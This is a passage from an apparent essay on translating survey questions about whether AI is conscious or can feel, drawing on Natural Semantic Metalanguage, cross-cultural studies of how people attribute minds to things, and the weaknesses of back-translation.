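English "feel" has several meanings, and only one of them is the prime FEEL. Goddard contrasts feeling sad with feeling someone's pulse and feeling that something is a good idea. NSM researchers identify the meaning they want with a test sentence, "When this happened, I felt something good/bad." To find FEEL in another language, a linguist tries to translate that sentence, then checks whether the word used for "felt" has other meanings too.

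In a study of verbs for "feel", Ovsjannikova notes that a database of shared word meanings lists feeling an emotion and feeling a surface separately, and links both to hearing. Italian *sentire*, which can mean both "feel" and "hear", is typical. In the Griffith chart, FEEL and HEAR may share a word.

In Kalam, a language of Papua New Guinea, the verb stem *g-* can mean DO, HAPPEN or FEEL. Goddard reports a sentence that can mean either "What's happened?" or "What has he done?", which suggests that the stem has separate meanings rather than one vague one. FEEL is easier to pick out because it has its own grammatical pattern. The person who feels something appears in the object form, so "I feel good" is roughly "me good feels".

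In Bunuba, an Aboriginal language of north-west Australia, one root can express SAY, DO, THINK, FEEL and HAPPEN. The linguist Emily Knight asked speakers how they would say "I know what you said but what are you thinking?" They added the word for "mouth" or "words" to show they meant saying, and the word for "head" to show they meant thinking. Goddard takes this as evidence that the root has distinct meanings. Alan Rumsey, another linguist who studied Bunuba, thinks it has a single meaning that covers both doing and saying.

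The added words don't settle whether the root has more than one meaning. English speakers can say "male cousin" and "female cousin", but "cousin" has a single meaning that doesn't specify sex. Knight's grammatical evidence is better. For example, when Bunuba speakers name the person addressed, the root can mean SAY but not THINK, whereas "cousin" follows the same grammar for either sex.

Even in a well-studied language, researchers can disagree about which word expresses FEEL. In a 1997 paper listed in NSM Approach's *Browsing results for Mental predicates*, Masayuki Onishi chose the Japanese noun *kimochi*, "feeling". Sukma and Netra report in *Mental Predicate Feel Subtype Feel and Think in Japanese* that Yuko Asano-Cavanagh later chose the verb *kanjiru*. A survey team would have to choose too, and *kanjiru* might attract more yes answers about a robot with pressure sensors because it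 also covers physical sensations, such as the feel of sand underfoot.

### Mind, *kokoro* and *chai*

NSM researchers have used the primes to compare words for the part of a person that nobody can see. In *Heart- and Soul-Like Constructs across Languages, Cultures, and Epochs*, Peeters introduces studies of several such words and observes that every language seems to have at least one, though their meanings differ. Wierzbicka includes the English "mind" among these words in *Two levels of verbal communication, universal and culture-specific*. The table shows the main lines of her 2014 explication of "someone's mind".

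| Line of the explication | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| "this something is part of this someone" | A mind belongs to a person |
| "people can't see this something" | It is invisible |
| "this something is not part of this someone's body" | It is not the brain |
| "something happens in this part" | This is true when the person is thinking |
| "this someone can think many things about many things" | Having a mind makes this possible |
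| "this someone can know many things about many things" | So is this |

Wierzbicka's explication of "mind" does not include FEEL. The omission is deliberate, since her shorter 1992 version also mentioned only thinking and knowing. She thinks that modern English speakers associate the mind mainly with thinking and knowing, whereas older writers also spoke of noble and innocent minds. She has a point, since a "brilliant mind" is a clever one. But people also say that grief preys on their mind or that they have peace of mind, and the explication doesn't account for either.

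Japanese *kokoro* has more to do with feeling. In research summarised in NSM Approach's *(E) kokoro 心*, Rie Hasada describes it as the seat of the emotions and says that Japanese people place it in the chest. Thinking can take place in the *hara*, or belly, for instance when someone gets angry after judging that another person has behaved badly. The following lines are a simplified illustration based on that description, and are not Hasada's own wording:

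- this something is part of this someone
- people can't see it
- when this someone feels something, something happens in this part
- because this someone has this part, this someone can feel many things

Replacing THINK and KNOW with FEEL changes the meaning of a survey question. An English speaker might say a chatbot has a mind because it solves equations, while a Japanese speaker with the same opinion of the chatbot might say it has no *kokoro*. *Kokoro* can also suggest sincerity, as "heart" does in English, so a mechanical apology from a chatbot would count against its having *kokoro*.

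Japanese has other words for invisible parts of a person. Hasada finds that *ki*, literally something like "breath", most often refers to mental activity. Svetanant (2013), in *Exploring personhood constructs through language*, describes *ki* as a kind of energy around the *kokoro* and says that it has no intellectual element. They may disagree only about what "mental" and "intellectual" mean, a kind of misunderstanding that NSM should prevent. In Asano-Cavanagh's analysis of *inochi* ("life") and *tamashii* ("soul"), an *inochi* can be part of someone only once, while a *tamashii* can be part of someone many times and cannot die. It would be hard to decide which word suits a chatbot that its makers can delete and restore from a backup.

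The Thai word *chai*, often spelled *jai*, is usually translated as "heart". Svetanant (2019), in *Tracing the Thai 'heart'*, describes it as a person's innermost secret part, which is linked to the body and can move and change its size, colour and temperature. A calm person has a cool *chai* and an impatient one a hot *chai*. When people are startled, their *chai* falls. "To understand" is *khao chai*, literally "to enter the *chai*". Thai speakers who say that a chatbot has understood a question are not claiming that it has a heart, just as English speakers who say they learned a poem by heart are not talking about the organ.

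Chinese *xin* is written with the same character as Japanese *kokoro* (心), but it is more firmly associated with thinking. The philosopher Mencius wrote in the fourth century BC that the function of the *xin* is to think. The word also has a moral sense, as in *liangxin*, "conscience". Modern Chinese speakers often attribute thinking to the brain, but they still use *xin* in many expressions for attention, worry and care.

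The next table shows what each word would imply about a system that reasons well and feels nothing. It also includes two words that Wierzbicka takes from the work of Carsten Levisen. The Danish *sind* can "boil", and people near the border can have a Danish or a German *sind*. In the creole language of Trinidad, *mine* comes from English "mind", but somebody with a good *mine* is above all a good person.

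| Word | What the invisible part is mainly for | Would the system have one? |
|---|---|---|
| English *mind* | thinking and knowing | Probably |
| Japanese *kokoro* | feeling | No |
| Thai *chai* | feeling and mood, sometimes understanding | Probably not |
| Chinese *xin* | thinking, feeling and moral sense | Only in part |
| Danish *sind* | character and deeper feelings | No |
| Trinidadian *mine* | being a good person | It would depend on how it behaved |

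Researchers who translated "Does AI have a mind?" with the usual dictionary words would therefore be asking different questions in different languages. They could avoid this by asking separately whether AI can think, know and feel, provided that those three words have counterparts in every language.

### Are FEEL, THINK and KNOW universal?

*Bad arguments*, a defence of the method, states the strong form of the NSM position: all languages have expressions for the same primes, and these combine in the same ways. The first large test, published in 1994, covered 39 of the primes in 16 languages. These included Thai, Japanese and Mandarin, and French was the only European language. According to Goddard, almost all the primes appeared in almost all the languages. That is impressive for such a varied group, but 16 is a small sample of the world's six or seven thousand languages.

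FEEL was on Wierzbicka's original list of 14. THINK and KNOW joined it later. Critics have since questioned all three.

The linguist Nicholas Evans doubts that Dalabon, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, has words for THINK and KNOW. In *Standing up your mind* (2007), he describes its rich vocabulary for attention, thought and forgetting, which has no word specifically for remembering. He argues that speakers mainly distinguish short-term from long-term mental states. They would then distinguish keeping a visitor's name in mind for an afternoon from having known a brother's name for years, rather than thinking from knowing.

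Wierzbicka says that she and Goddard answered Evans in print in 2014. In their view, field linguists interpret unfamiliar words more coherently if they paraphrase them in primes instead of relying on ordinary English. This is good advice, because a description such as "have in mind for a long time" brings in the English word "mind", as the title of Evans's paper does. But it doesn't show that Dalabon speakers distinguish THINK from KNOW. To show that, we would need sentences in which they contrast the two, such as "I thought he was here, but I didn't know."

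Evans is a more sympathetic critic than this dispute suggests. In *Kayardild*, Evans (1994) found that most of the primes were easy to translate into another Australian language, and distinguished whether people can express a meaning from whether they have a word for it. *The Knowing Ear* (Evans and Wilkins 1998) shows that Australian languages regularly form words for "think" and "know" from words for "hear". English speakers similarly say "I see" to mean "I understand". The origin of such words doesn't show whether speakers now distinguish the two meanings.

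Daniel Everett's claims about Pirahã, a language of the Amazon, are less relevant to questions about machines. He says that it has no words for ONE, TWO or ALL. Goddard and Wierzbicka also dispute this, but in a later experiment Everett and his colleagues found that speakers used the supposed word for "one" for as many as six objects when the number of objects was decreasing. That is strong evidence that the word means something like "a small amount". If Everett is right, the list of universal primes is too long, but FEEL could still be on it.

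The anthropologist Catherine Lutz raised a different difficulty after living on Ifaluk, a small atoll in Micronesia. The Ifaluk word *nunuwan* covers much of what English speakers divide into thought and emotion. Lutz asked what Western researchers were comparing other people's psychology with, if their own terms were also local. Wierzbicka welcomes the question and also applies it to the word "mind", but she keeps FEEL and THINK. NSM can explain a mixed word by joining the two, as in "someone thinks like this; because of this, this someone feels something". English "worry" also mixes thinking and feeling, yet English speakers can tell the two apart. A better test would be whether people on Ifaluk can say that a newborn with a stomach ache feels something bad without implying that the baby is thinking about the ache.

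Two other challenges concern FEEL directly. George van Driem denied in 2004 that Nepali has a word for it, and Goddard replied in 2008. In 2017 Lillian Brise raised careful doubts about FEEL in Igala, a language of Nigeria. Wierzbicka admitted in 2021 that these doubts had not yet been fully answered in print. So the evidence for FEEL is good, but the claim that it exists in every language remains unproved.

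A pollster doesn't need a claim that strong. A survey in 20 countries needs a phrase for "feel something bad" only in the languages of those countries. Those languages can lack a special word for FEEL, as long as the whole sentence makes the meaning clear.

### Objections to paraphrase

Dirk Geeraerts and his colleagues object that the method itself is reductionist. Goddard replies that an explication shows what a meaning's complexity consists of without making the meaning any less complex. His explication of "dogs", for example, runs to well over a page.

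Asifa Majid defends the use of pictures and video clips to compare words across languages. Wierzbicka answers that nobody can film a soul. The same is true of pain, but a researcher could show people in Bangkok and Rome the same clip of somebody stubbing a toe and ask them to describe what that person feels. The researcher could then find out which words they use for pain without first having to translate "pain".

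A paraphrase also leaves out detail. "Someone feels something bad in part of the body" fits toothache, itching and cold feet. A longer explication could separate them, for instance by adding what the person wants to do to that part of the body. Like any dictionary definition, though, it would not tell someone who had never had toothache what it feels like. The difference between an itch and an ache hardly matters in a survey about whether machines can suffer.

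Others suspect that NSM researchers find their primes too easily. One critic, Cattelain, accepted only cases in which a language has a separate word for a prime. That test is too strict, because English would fail it for FEEL. But the NSM standard is loose in places. A prime can be a phrase or an ending, and it can share a word with another prime. When David Nash and David Wilkins argued that the Australian language Warlpiri has no word for PARTS, Wierzbicka replied that its speakers can say that the body "has many things". She is probably right that they would understand one another perfectly well. Still, if a prime can be any expression that conveys the meaning in context, it is hard to imagine a language that would count as lacking it.

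The order in which researchers work adds to this worry. Goddard says that ideally they would identify the simplest meanings in each language independently and then compare the lists. Nobody has had the time to do that on a large scale. Instead, researchers start with primes derived from English and other European languages and look for matches in other languages. A researcher who sets out to find a word for FEEL is more likely to report one than a researcher who sets out to learn how people talk.

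Boas (2025) compares NSM with frame semantics, which describes a word through the type of situation it belongs to. He finds that the two differ in how they use recorded texts, how reproducible their analyses are, and how far evidence can refute them. The two Japanese candidates for FEEL suggest that NSM analyses are not always easy to reproduce. This matters less for surveys, because pollsters can treat an explication as a first draft and test it on respondents.

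### Two drafts about a machine

The following drafts are illustrations, and no survey has used them:

- **Draft A:** this thing can feel something
- **Draft B:** this thing can feel something bad

These descriptions contain no scholarly words. The word CAN shows that the question is about a capacity, as the Polish version of the EU treaty does for animals, so a machine that is switched off could still qualify. The table shows which senses of "conscious" and "sentient" these descriptions preserve.

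| Sense | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | Lost | Lost |
| Aware of its surroundings | Lost, unless it feels them | Lost |
| Aware of itself | Lost | Lost |
| Having any felt experience | Kept in part | Kept only for unpleasant feelings |
| Able to suffer | Included, but not singled out | Kept |
| Able to enjoy things | Included, but not singled out | Lost |

Draft A is narrower than it looks, because SEE and HEAR are separate primes. A system that had only neutral visual experiences would be conscious in the philosophers' sense, but many people would say that it sees and doesn't feel. Adding "this thing can see something" would not help much, because people say that of a doorbell with a camera. To cover self-awareness, the draft would need a line such as "this thing can think like this: 'something is happening to me now'". A chatbot can easily write that sentence, so respondents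 would have to decide whether writing it counts as thinking it.

Draft B comes close to German *Leidensfähigkeit*, the capacity to suffer. A second item with "good" in place of "bad" would cover pleasure, and the two together would match "sentience" in the narrow sense. They would have to be separate sentences because NSM has no "or". But ordinary readers don't know that FEEL has only one meaning here, and some might take "feel something bad" to mean detecting a danger, as a smoke alarm does, or feeling guilty.

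Both drafts may also break a rule of NSM. The Griffith chart gives patterns for FEEL only with a person as the subject, usually SOMEONE, and its instructions limit writers to the permitted patterns. "This thing" is a form of SOMETHING, so on a strict reading the drafts are ungrammatical.

Published explications are less strict. In *A Semantic Menagerie*, Goddard (2018) defines "creatures" as "something living" and adds "something like this can move" and "something like this can feel something". This makes SOMETHING a possible subject of FEEL, at least when it is alive. Goddard thinks most or all languages may have a word with this meaning, but says nobody has tested this thoroughly. In his explication of "dogs", owners often think of a pet as "someone", which suggests that people can come to see a thing that feels as a person.

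According to his explication of "animals", people think animals can feel many things but can't know as much as people do, say things with words, or consider whether an action would be good or bad. A chatbot is almost the opposite, because it produces words and moral advice, but whether it feels anything is disputed.

Goddard also considers adding to the definition of "fish" the widespread belief that they don't feel something bad, as people do, when something bad happens to their bodies, but he leaves the question open. If this belief were part of the meaning, anybody who said that fish feel pain as people do would be misusing the word. That seems wrong, since biologists and anglers argue about whether fish do. The same caution applies to "machine". Some people may regard "it can't feel anything" as part of the word's meaning, much as a human brain is part of *yishi* in the Chinese textbook's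 definition, and a pollster would learn little about chatbots from their answers.

The choice between SOMETHING and SOMEONE could therefore influence the answers of people who have no firm opinion. "This thing can feel something" may sound false because "thing" suggests a lifeless object. "This someone can feel something" presupposes that the machine is a someone before respondents have considered whether it feels.

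The simplest solution is to use the system's name, as in "ChatGPT can feel something bad". A name is not a prime, but the question has to identify the machine somehow, and a name does so without calling it a thing or a person. This won't work in every language. Cree verbs, for example, have different forms for animate and inanimate subjects, so the translator would still have to choose one for ChatGPT.

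## What studies in several languages have found about mind attribution

"Do beetles get hungry?" is much easier to translate than "Are beetles conscious?" In a study published in 2021, a team led by the psychologist Kara Weisman asked questions of the first kind to 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. Weisman had already used this method with Americans because she thinks most people find it hard to answer questions like "What is consciousness?" (Stanford News, 2017).

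### Beetles, ghosts and mobile phones

The researchers asked about things as different as a rock, a mobile phone, a beetle, a child and a ghost, according to UMass Amherst, where one of the team's anthropologists works. Their questions covered 23 capacities, such as getting hungry, feeling pain, feeling proud and remembering things. Sloat writes in *The psychological concept that may change how you process your emotions* that the researchers approached adults in public places such as a bus station and asked for five minutes of their time. They found most of the children through primary schools.

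The table gives invented answers from one person, to show how researchers can get from small questions to large concepts.

| | Gets hungry? | Feels pain? | Remembers things? | Works things out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A beetle | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A ghost | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A mobile phone | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A rock | No | No | No | No |

Suppose someone's answers about hunger and pain always agree with each other, and so do their answers about remembering and working things out. The answers form two groups, even though the person has said nothing about bodies or minds. Real answers are messier, so the researchers looked for such groups with factor analysis, the method Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis used on Americans' opinions about language models.

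In all five countries, adults and children separated thinking from bodily sensation. Weisman told Sloat that people sometimes credit a chicken with hunger and pain but not memory, and that they sometimes attribute mental abilities without bodily ones. People might well credit chatbots with memory but not pain. A pollster in any of these countries can reasonably expect respondents to distinguish "Can ChatGPT remember things?" from "Can ChatGPT feel pain?"

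Other researchers have found a different number of groups. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* presents four studies in which a single scale was enough, running from chairs, rocks and dead people at the bottom to adult humans at the top. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an adult human can do nearly everything a beetle can and a rock can do none of it, so one scale will describe a long list of familiar things quite well. The scale would describe a chatbot badly if people think the chatbot reasons better than a dog and feels less than a beetle.

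In *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, Willard and McNamara found two dimensions of mind attribution among 186 American adults and 202 Canadian students, roughly planning and acting (agency) and feeling (experience). They also studied people in Fiji, and found cultural differences in all their analyses. They conclude that it is too early for confident claims about how people everywhere think of minds. They suggest that European philosophers' long admiration for reason may have taught Westerners to rank intellect above emotion, and perhaps to imagine a God who acts but does not feel.

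### Where emotion belongs

Weisman's team found much less agreement about emotions. American, Thai and Chinese adults treated love, pride and sadness as a third group, which the researchers call "heart", alongside "body" and "mind". Adults in Ghana and Vanuatu had no such group. Ghanaian adults grouped love and pride with the mental abilities, while adults in Vanuatu grouped happiness with the mental abilities and pride with the bodily ones. Children in each country resembled the adults around them most in separating mind from body and least in how they grouped emotions, which suggests that people learn to group emotions later.

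Chinese adults kept emotion and thought apart, as Americans did, even though *xin* covers both thinking and feeling. We should therefore be careful about inferring people's concepts from dictionary definitions. The people who partly combined emotion and thought included Ghanaians, whose official language is English.

The researchers attribute the differences to what people value. According to UMass Amherst, ideas about the mind in Ghana reflect a need to protect private thoughts from malevolent people, while those in Vanuatu reflect a need to keep social harmony.

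The psychologist Bertram Malle offers a more technical explanation in a published comment, *What the mind is* (2021). He accepts that people in diverse cultures share a conception of mind, but points out that the 23 capacities included nothing about morality or understanding other people. In earlier American studies that did include them, these capacities formed a strong group of their own, and emotions moved closer to bodily experience. Malle suspects the same might happen in Ghana and Vanuatu. If respondents there had also judged whether a beetle can tell right from wrong, emotion and thought might have looked less alike by comparison, and the five countries might have agreed more.

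The difference could also come from the translation. English speakers can be proud of a daughter's exam results, or too proud to apologise. If the Bislama translation of "feel proud" mainly suggests the pride that stops someone apologising, people in Vanuatu were judging a different emotion from the one Americans had in mind. Sloat mentions that the variation may come partly from people interpreting the same emotion as positive or negative. We can't tell from the grouping of the answers whether people in Vanuatu think differently about pride or were thinking about a different emotion.

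For most of the capacities, though, the method is fairly resistant to small translation errors. Suppose the Thai phrase for "feel pain" also covers mild discomfort. More Thais would then say yes about the beetle, but they would still mostly be the ones who think it gets hungry, so the two capacities would stay in the same group. The error would, however, make it wrong to compare the percentages of Thais and Americans who think that beetles feel pain, and polls about conscious machines nearly always compare percentages.

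### Was "conscious" on the list?

HRI Scale Database's *Rethinking People's Conception of Mental Life* (2025) lists the 40 items from Weisman's earlier American study (2017), which include "being conscious" and "being self-aware". Both are under "body", along with getting hungry, experiencing pain and feeling nauseated, while love, pride and guilt are under "heart".

The "body" list also contains "doing computations", probably because people who thought something could get hungry tended to deny that it could compute. A strong negative relationship puts an item on the list just as a positive one does. If "being conscious" is there because of a positive relationship, Americans in 2017 tended to call something conscious if they thought it could be hungry or in pain. They answered five years before ChatGPT and might group the items differently now.

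The items quoted in accounts of the five-country study are plainer, and "conscious" is not among them. This made the translators' work easier, but it means the study provides no evidence about *yishi* or *winyan*. Adding just one item would reveal something about them. If answers about *yishi* grouped with answers about remembering in China, while answers about "conscious" grouped with answers about pain in the United States, the percentages for the two words would not be comparable.

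### Thinking and believing in five languages

The five-country study was part of the Mind and Spirit project at Stanford University, whose members argued at length about whether they could compare ideas of the mind at all. In *What anthropologists can learn from psychologists, and the other way around*, Weisman and Luhrmann (2020) recall spending months writing, translating and back-translating the questions for the project's long interviews. They adapted details that would have been distracting if translated exactly, so a character called John in California might become Xiaofeng in Shanghai. They warn that people in different places may still interpret an identical question "quite differently", which is why they combined surveys with long conversations and fieldwork.

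In related experiments from the same project, reported in *To Believe Is Not to Think*, Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021) tested whether people in the same five countries distinguish religious belief from ordinary opinion. The words for these have no exact match across languages, so the researchers chose a pair of verbs in each language with the help of native speakers and anthropologists.

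| Language | Closer to "think" | Closer to "believe" |
|---|---|---|
| English | think | believe |
| Fante (Ghana) | dwen | gye dzi |
| Thai | khit | chuea |
| Mandarin | renwei | xiangxin |
| Bislama (Vanuatu) | ting | bilif |

In the first experiment, 344 people completed 25 sentences by choosing one of the two verbs. Some sentences were religious, such as one about Jesus dying for human sins, and others were factual, such as one about Brazil being in South America. In Ghana a research assistant read the sentences aloud, since people rarely write Fante. In every country people chose the "believe" verb more often for the religious sentences. When 388 other people filled the gap with any word they liked, the same difference appeared.

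The third experiment, with 328 people, changed only the story before the final sentence. Kerry refuses aspirin for her headaches because her medical school teaches that water is the cure, while Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer is. Respondents chose whether to say that each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure. In four countries, they used the "believe" verb more after the religious stories. The rural Ghanaian sample showed no clear difference, though a small group of Ghanaian undergraduates seemed to show one.

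Van Leeuwen and colleagues back-translated everything, but their evidence is that speakers of each language used their verbs for "think" and "believe" to mark a similar contrast. They did not assume that *xiangxin* means exactly what "believe" means. Researchers could study words for "conscious" in the same way, using stories about sleepers, newborns and thermostats instead of stories about aspirin.

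The choice of verb matters for polls too. If a Mandarin translation of the AIMS question about ChatGPT began with *xiangxin* instead of *renwei*, it might sound like a question about faith, and respondents who regard conscious machines as a cult belief might be quicker to say no. Nobody seems to have tested whether the verb changes people's answers.

### Animals in 15 countries

Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026) covered many more languages in *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*. They interviewed 1,025 children and teenagers and 190 adults from 33 communities in countries including Peru, Zambia, Syria, Indonesia, Japan and Germany. Interviewers asked whether animals have thoughts and whether they have feelings. If someone said yes, they asked whether animals think or feel like humans or differently.

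The table shows the answers that the researchers' statistical model predicts for a child of nearly 11, the average age.

| | Thoughts | Feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Animals have them | 88% | 97% |
| They are like human ones | 9% | 65% |
| They are partly like human ones | 13% | 18% |
| They are different | 78% | 17% |

Local collaborators translated "thoughts" and "feelings" with whatever words seemed most suitable or most familiar to children. The researchers had chosen the English word "feelings" because it covers sensations and intuitions as well as emotions. A familiar word in another language may well be narrower. Indonesian *perasaan*, for example, tends to mean emotion, so an Indonesian child might think of a dog's sadness more than its pain. The answers were also translated into English or German, sometimes through a third language, such as French for interviews from the Republic of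 the Congo.

Children in 31 of the 33 communities were more likely to say that animals' thoughts differ from ours than that they are the same. Bad translation probably doesn't explain this main result, because errors in so many languages are unlikely to all push the answers in the same direction. The differences between countries are less certain. For children of average age, the estimated chance of saying that animals have thoughts ranged from 24% in one community to 99% in another, and translation could account for some of that spread. The coders who sorted the answers also agreed almost perfectly on whether a person had said that animals have thoughts or feelings, but only moderately on whether the person had called them human-like.

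Comparisons within a country help because people in the same country are more likely to share a language. Among adults, the modelled probability of saying that animals think differently from humans was 80% in urban communities and 57% in rural ones. Translation can't easily explain that gap, except where urban and rural people speak different languages, as they do in parts of Indonesia and Namibia. Rural adults may have a higher opinion of animals' thinking because they live with animals such as goats.

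Social norms, as well as vocabulary and beliefs, may affect how people answer questions about minds. Among the Hai||om, hunter-gatherers in Namibia, the model predicted that a 17-year-old would most likely say that animals have no thoughts (70%, against 21% for yes). Yet Hai||om adults credited animals with thoughts and feelings about as readily as adults elsewhere. Neldner and colleagues point to a local reluctance to guess what goes on in other minds, which the teenagers may have been learning to observe. If so, some who answered no meant something like "that isn't for me to say". A survey about AI could collect similar answers even if every word were translated correctly.

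### Pleasure, pain and moral standing

People's judgements about minds matter partly because they affect whom people want to protect. Jaeger and Bosten (2026), in *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing*, surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines through the online platform Toloka. They compared sentience, in the narrow sense, with agency, the capacity to find one's way in the world and in social relationships. In all six countries, the moral standing people gave an entity was most strongly related to how sentient they thought it was.

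The abstract does not name the survey languages, but the result depends on them less than a percentage would. If the Portuguese word for "pain" were a little stronger than the Arabic one, Brazilians would give every entity a lower score, but a dog would still score above a fish and a fish above a stone, and people would still want to protect the entities that scored higher. A vague translation is more worrying. If "agency" were translated vaguely in several languages, people's ratings of it would be less consistent and would predict less, and sentience would seem the stronger predictor partly for that reason. It would be surprising, though, if that happened in six countries as different as these.

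This gives pollsters a reason to ask about pleasure and pain directly. If those are the capacities people connect with moral standing, an answer about *winyan* or *conscience* is a poor guide to whether they would want a machine protected.

### AI consciousness in five countries

The talk *Cross-cultural perceptions of AI* presented a study of what 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States thought about consciousness in AI itself. The abstract doesn't specify the language used in the study. The researchers could have used English in all five countries, and if they used only English, the study compares nationalities and provides no direct evidence about translation.

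People who credited AI with more agency or more experience were also more likely to call it conscious. Experience was the better predictor of whether they thought AI is conscious now, and agency of whether they thought it will be conscious in the future. Respondents may believe that machines will begin to feel once they are independent enough. Or they may understand "conscious" differently in the two questions, thinking of inner feeling when they picture the chatbot on their phone and of something closer to the intelligent beings of science fiction when they picture the future. Either way, two questions that use the same adjective may not measure the same thing, even in one language.

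The countries differed in how conscious people thought AI is today, but less in what they expected for the future. Surveying everyone in one language would avoid translation, but respondents might still understand the words differently. Many Indians and South Africans learn English as a second or third language, and a Hindi speaker may understand "conscious" partly through *cetnā* and its political associations.

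For the dissertation *Interconnected consciousness* (University of the Witwatersrand), Hall (2025) asked 125 African participants to explain in their own words what consciousness is and what it is for. They mostly described awareness (including perception and recognising oneself) and thinking (such as making decisions and solving problems). Some added a spiritual or communal side. Many doubted that AI could be conscious, saying it has no living body, lacks emotional depth and does not belong to a culture.

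Participants' definitions of consciousness don't fully match their reasons for doubting that a chatbot has it. A chatbot solves problems, which should satisfy part of the definition, but participants judged it not conscious because it lacks a body and emotions. Perhaps people define "consciousness" by what it does but decide whether something has it by what kind of thing it is. The American items from 2017 hint at the same pattern, since "being conscious" was grouped with hunger and nausea, and few people would define it that way. A survey that collects only definitions, or only yes-or-no answers, would not detect this mismatch.

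Researchers can also choose countries so that some of them share a language. *Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism across five countries* examines how readily 741 adults in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico and Spain see human traits in other species. Mexicans and Spaniards can read almost the same questionnaire, and Indonesian and Malay are closely related. A difference between Mexico and Spain would therefore be better evidence about beliefs than a difference between Mexico and Indonesia. Choosing countries this way would also suit a study of AI.

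### A robot called Jimmy

If ordinary people lack the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness, a question about it won't work in any language, including English. In 2010, the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery tested whether people have the concept, using a story about Jimmy, a simple robot with wheels, grasping arms and a video camera for eyes. Jimmy picks out a red box in one version and receives an electric shock in another. People without philosophical training tended to say that Jimmy saw red but did not feel pain, while philosophers tended to deny both.

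Sytsma and Machery argued that non-philosophers don't group seeing red with feeling pain, and care more about whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. Their argument fits Jaeger and Bosten's finding about moral standing fairly well.

However, "saw" may mean only that the camera works, and so may "experienced" in Sytsma and Ozdemir's later version. An English speaker who has the philosophers' concept but uses "see" loosely would give the same answers as one who lacks the concept. The Jimmy studies therefore show that questions about seeing are a bad way to measure belief in machine consciousness, but it is less clear what they show about people's concepts.

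Philosophers have long argued about a thought experiment in which the people of a whole nation imitate the neurons of a brain (described in Comșa, *AI and Consciousness*, 2026). Most find it absurd that the nation as a whole could be in pain. Another 2010 study, by Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian, asked people in Hong Kong and the United States about the feelings of groups, and found people in Hong Kong more willing to accept them. The researchers concluded that the intuition against group consciousness is partly cultural.

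Ordinary usage complicates this comparison too. Someone who accepts that a company is upset may mean that the company itself has a feeling, or only that its employees are upset. Speakers in two places can agree about what companies are but differ in how freely they talk like this. It would help to ask whether the company could be upset if nobody who works there was. Asking the same question about a chatbot that says it is sorry would let respondents say that the regret belongs to the engineers, as some Chinese Marxists might think.

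### Polls in more than one language

Research on whether the public thinks AI is conscious is still largely American. Comșa cites survey evidence that belief in conscious language models is growing, including two American samples, one of them from AIMS. She concludes that researchers should study perceived consciousness more, because they can measure it but can't currently determine whether AI is actually conscious. Studying it outside the English-speaking world will require translated and checked questions. Few exist, though Sarda Gou, Marchesi and colleagues (2026) have validated one scale in Italian, in *The Awareness Attribution Scale*.

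The most ambitious multilingual effort is probably Global Dialogues, run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that surveys people in dozens of countries about AI. Because its participants answer in several languages, it is more promising for this purpose than another American sample. But the translated wording of its questions about AI consciousness does not seem to be published. If a poll like this found that French speakers were unusually reluctant to call AI conscious, a reader would need the French questionnaire to know whether they had rejected *une IA consciente* or an AI with *une conscience*.

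## Translating and testing a question about machine consciousness

Suppose that, in every country, 60% of people would say ChatGPT is aware of what users tell it, and 10% would say it feels anything. (These numbers are invented.) A pollster instead asks whether ChatGPT is "conscious", which some people take to mean "aware" and others "able to feel". In a country whose speakers split evenly between the two readings, 35% say yes. In a country where 80% read it as "aware" and 20% as "able to feel", 50% say yes, because 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50. Belief in conscious machines seems 15 points higher in the second country, although people in both have the same beliefs about ChatGPT.

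The calculation assumes that how people read the word is unrelated to their opinion of chatbots. If sceptics tend to choose the stricter reading, the percentages will differ but still depend on the word. Careful translation can narrow such gaps, and statistical tests can sometimes detect those that remain.

### What back-translation misses

The best-known check is back-translation. One person translates the English questionnaire, another translates the result back into English, and the researchers compare the two English texts. Researchers who know no Thai can check a Thai questionnaire this way, which probably explains much of the method's popularity.

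The drawback is that nobody assesses the Thai itself. In *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, Behr and Hanke (2019) give an example of the method working. A mention of charities' "campaigning" came back as "election campaigning" because the translator had used *Wahlkampf*, the German word for an election campaign. But the method missed a problem with "I have felt downhearted and depressed". The German version used *depressiv*, which suggests an illness more than a low mood, and the back-translator wrote "depressed". The method also raised a false alarm when "a club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", although the translation was fine.

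These examples come from *Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017), which used records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. Behr had native speakers check the translations directly and found many problems that back-translation had missed. Other people who repeated the comparison of the English texts did not flag the same flaws.

Back-translation is also likely to miss problems with words for consciousness. A competent translator will turn *L'IA a-t-elle une conscience ?* back into "Does AI have consciousness?", which doesn't show that a French reader might think of morals. Chinese *yishi* and Japanese *ishiki* would also both come back as "consciousness".

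The Awareness Attribution Scale consists of 14 statements, such as "can think about an idea", and people rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that each one applies to a robot or another entity. Sarda Gou and colleagues started their Italian version with a machine translation, which two Italian speakers corrected. Only one of the two knew what the scale was meant to measure. A translator who had not seen the original English then translated the Italian back into English, and experts discussed each item.

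Back-translation revealed an ambiguity in the Italian draft of "can understand why it has its own identity". The back-translator translated *può comprendere perché ha una propria identità* as "can understand because it has its own identity", since *perché* means both "why" and "because". The team replaced *perché* with *per quale motivo*, "for what reason". The back-translator rendered another item as "knows to have its own identity", but the team kept the Italian because only the English was awkward.

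In *può vivere illusioni ottiche*, the Italian for "can experience optical illusions", *vivere* is a normal verb for having an experience, but it also means "to live", which might make some people less willing to agree that a robot can do it. Back-translation would not reveal this possible problem, because the back-translator would write "experience".

### Translating as a team

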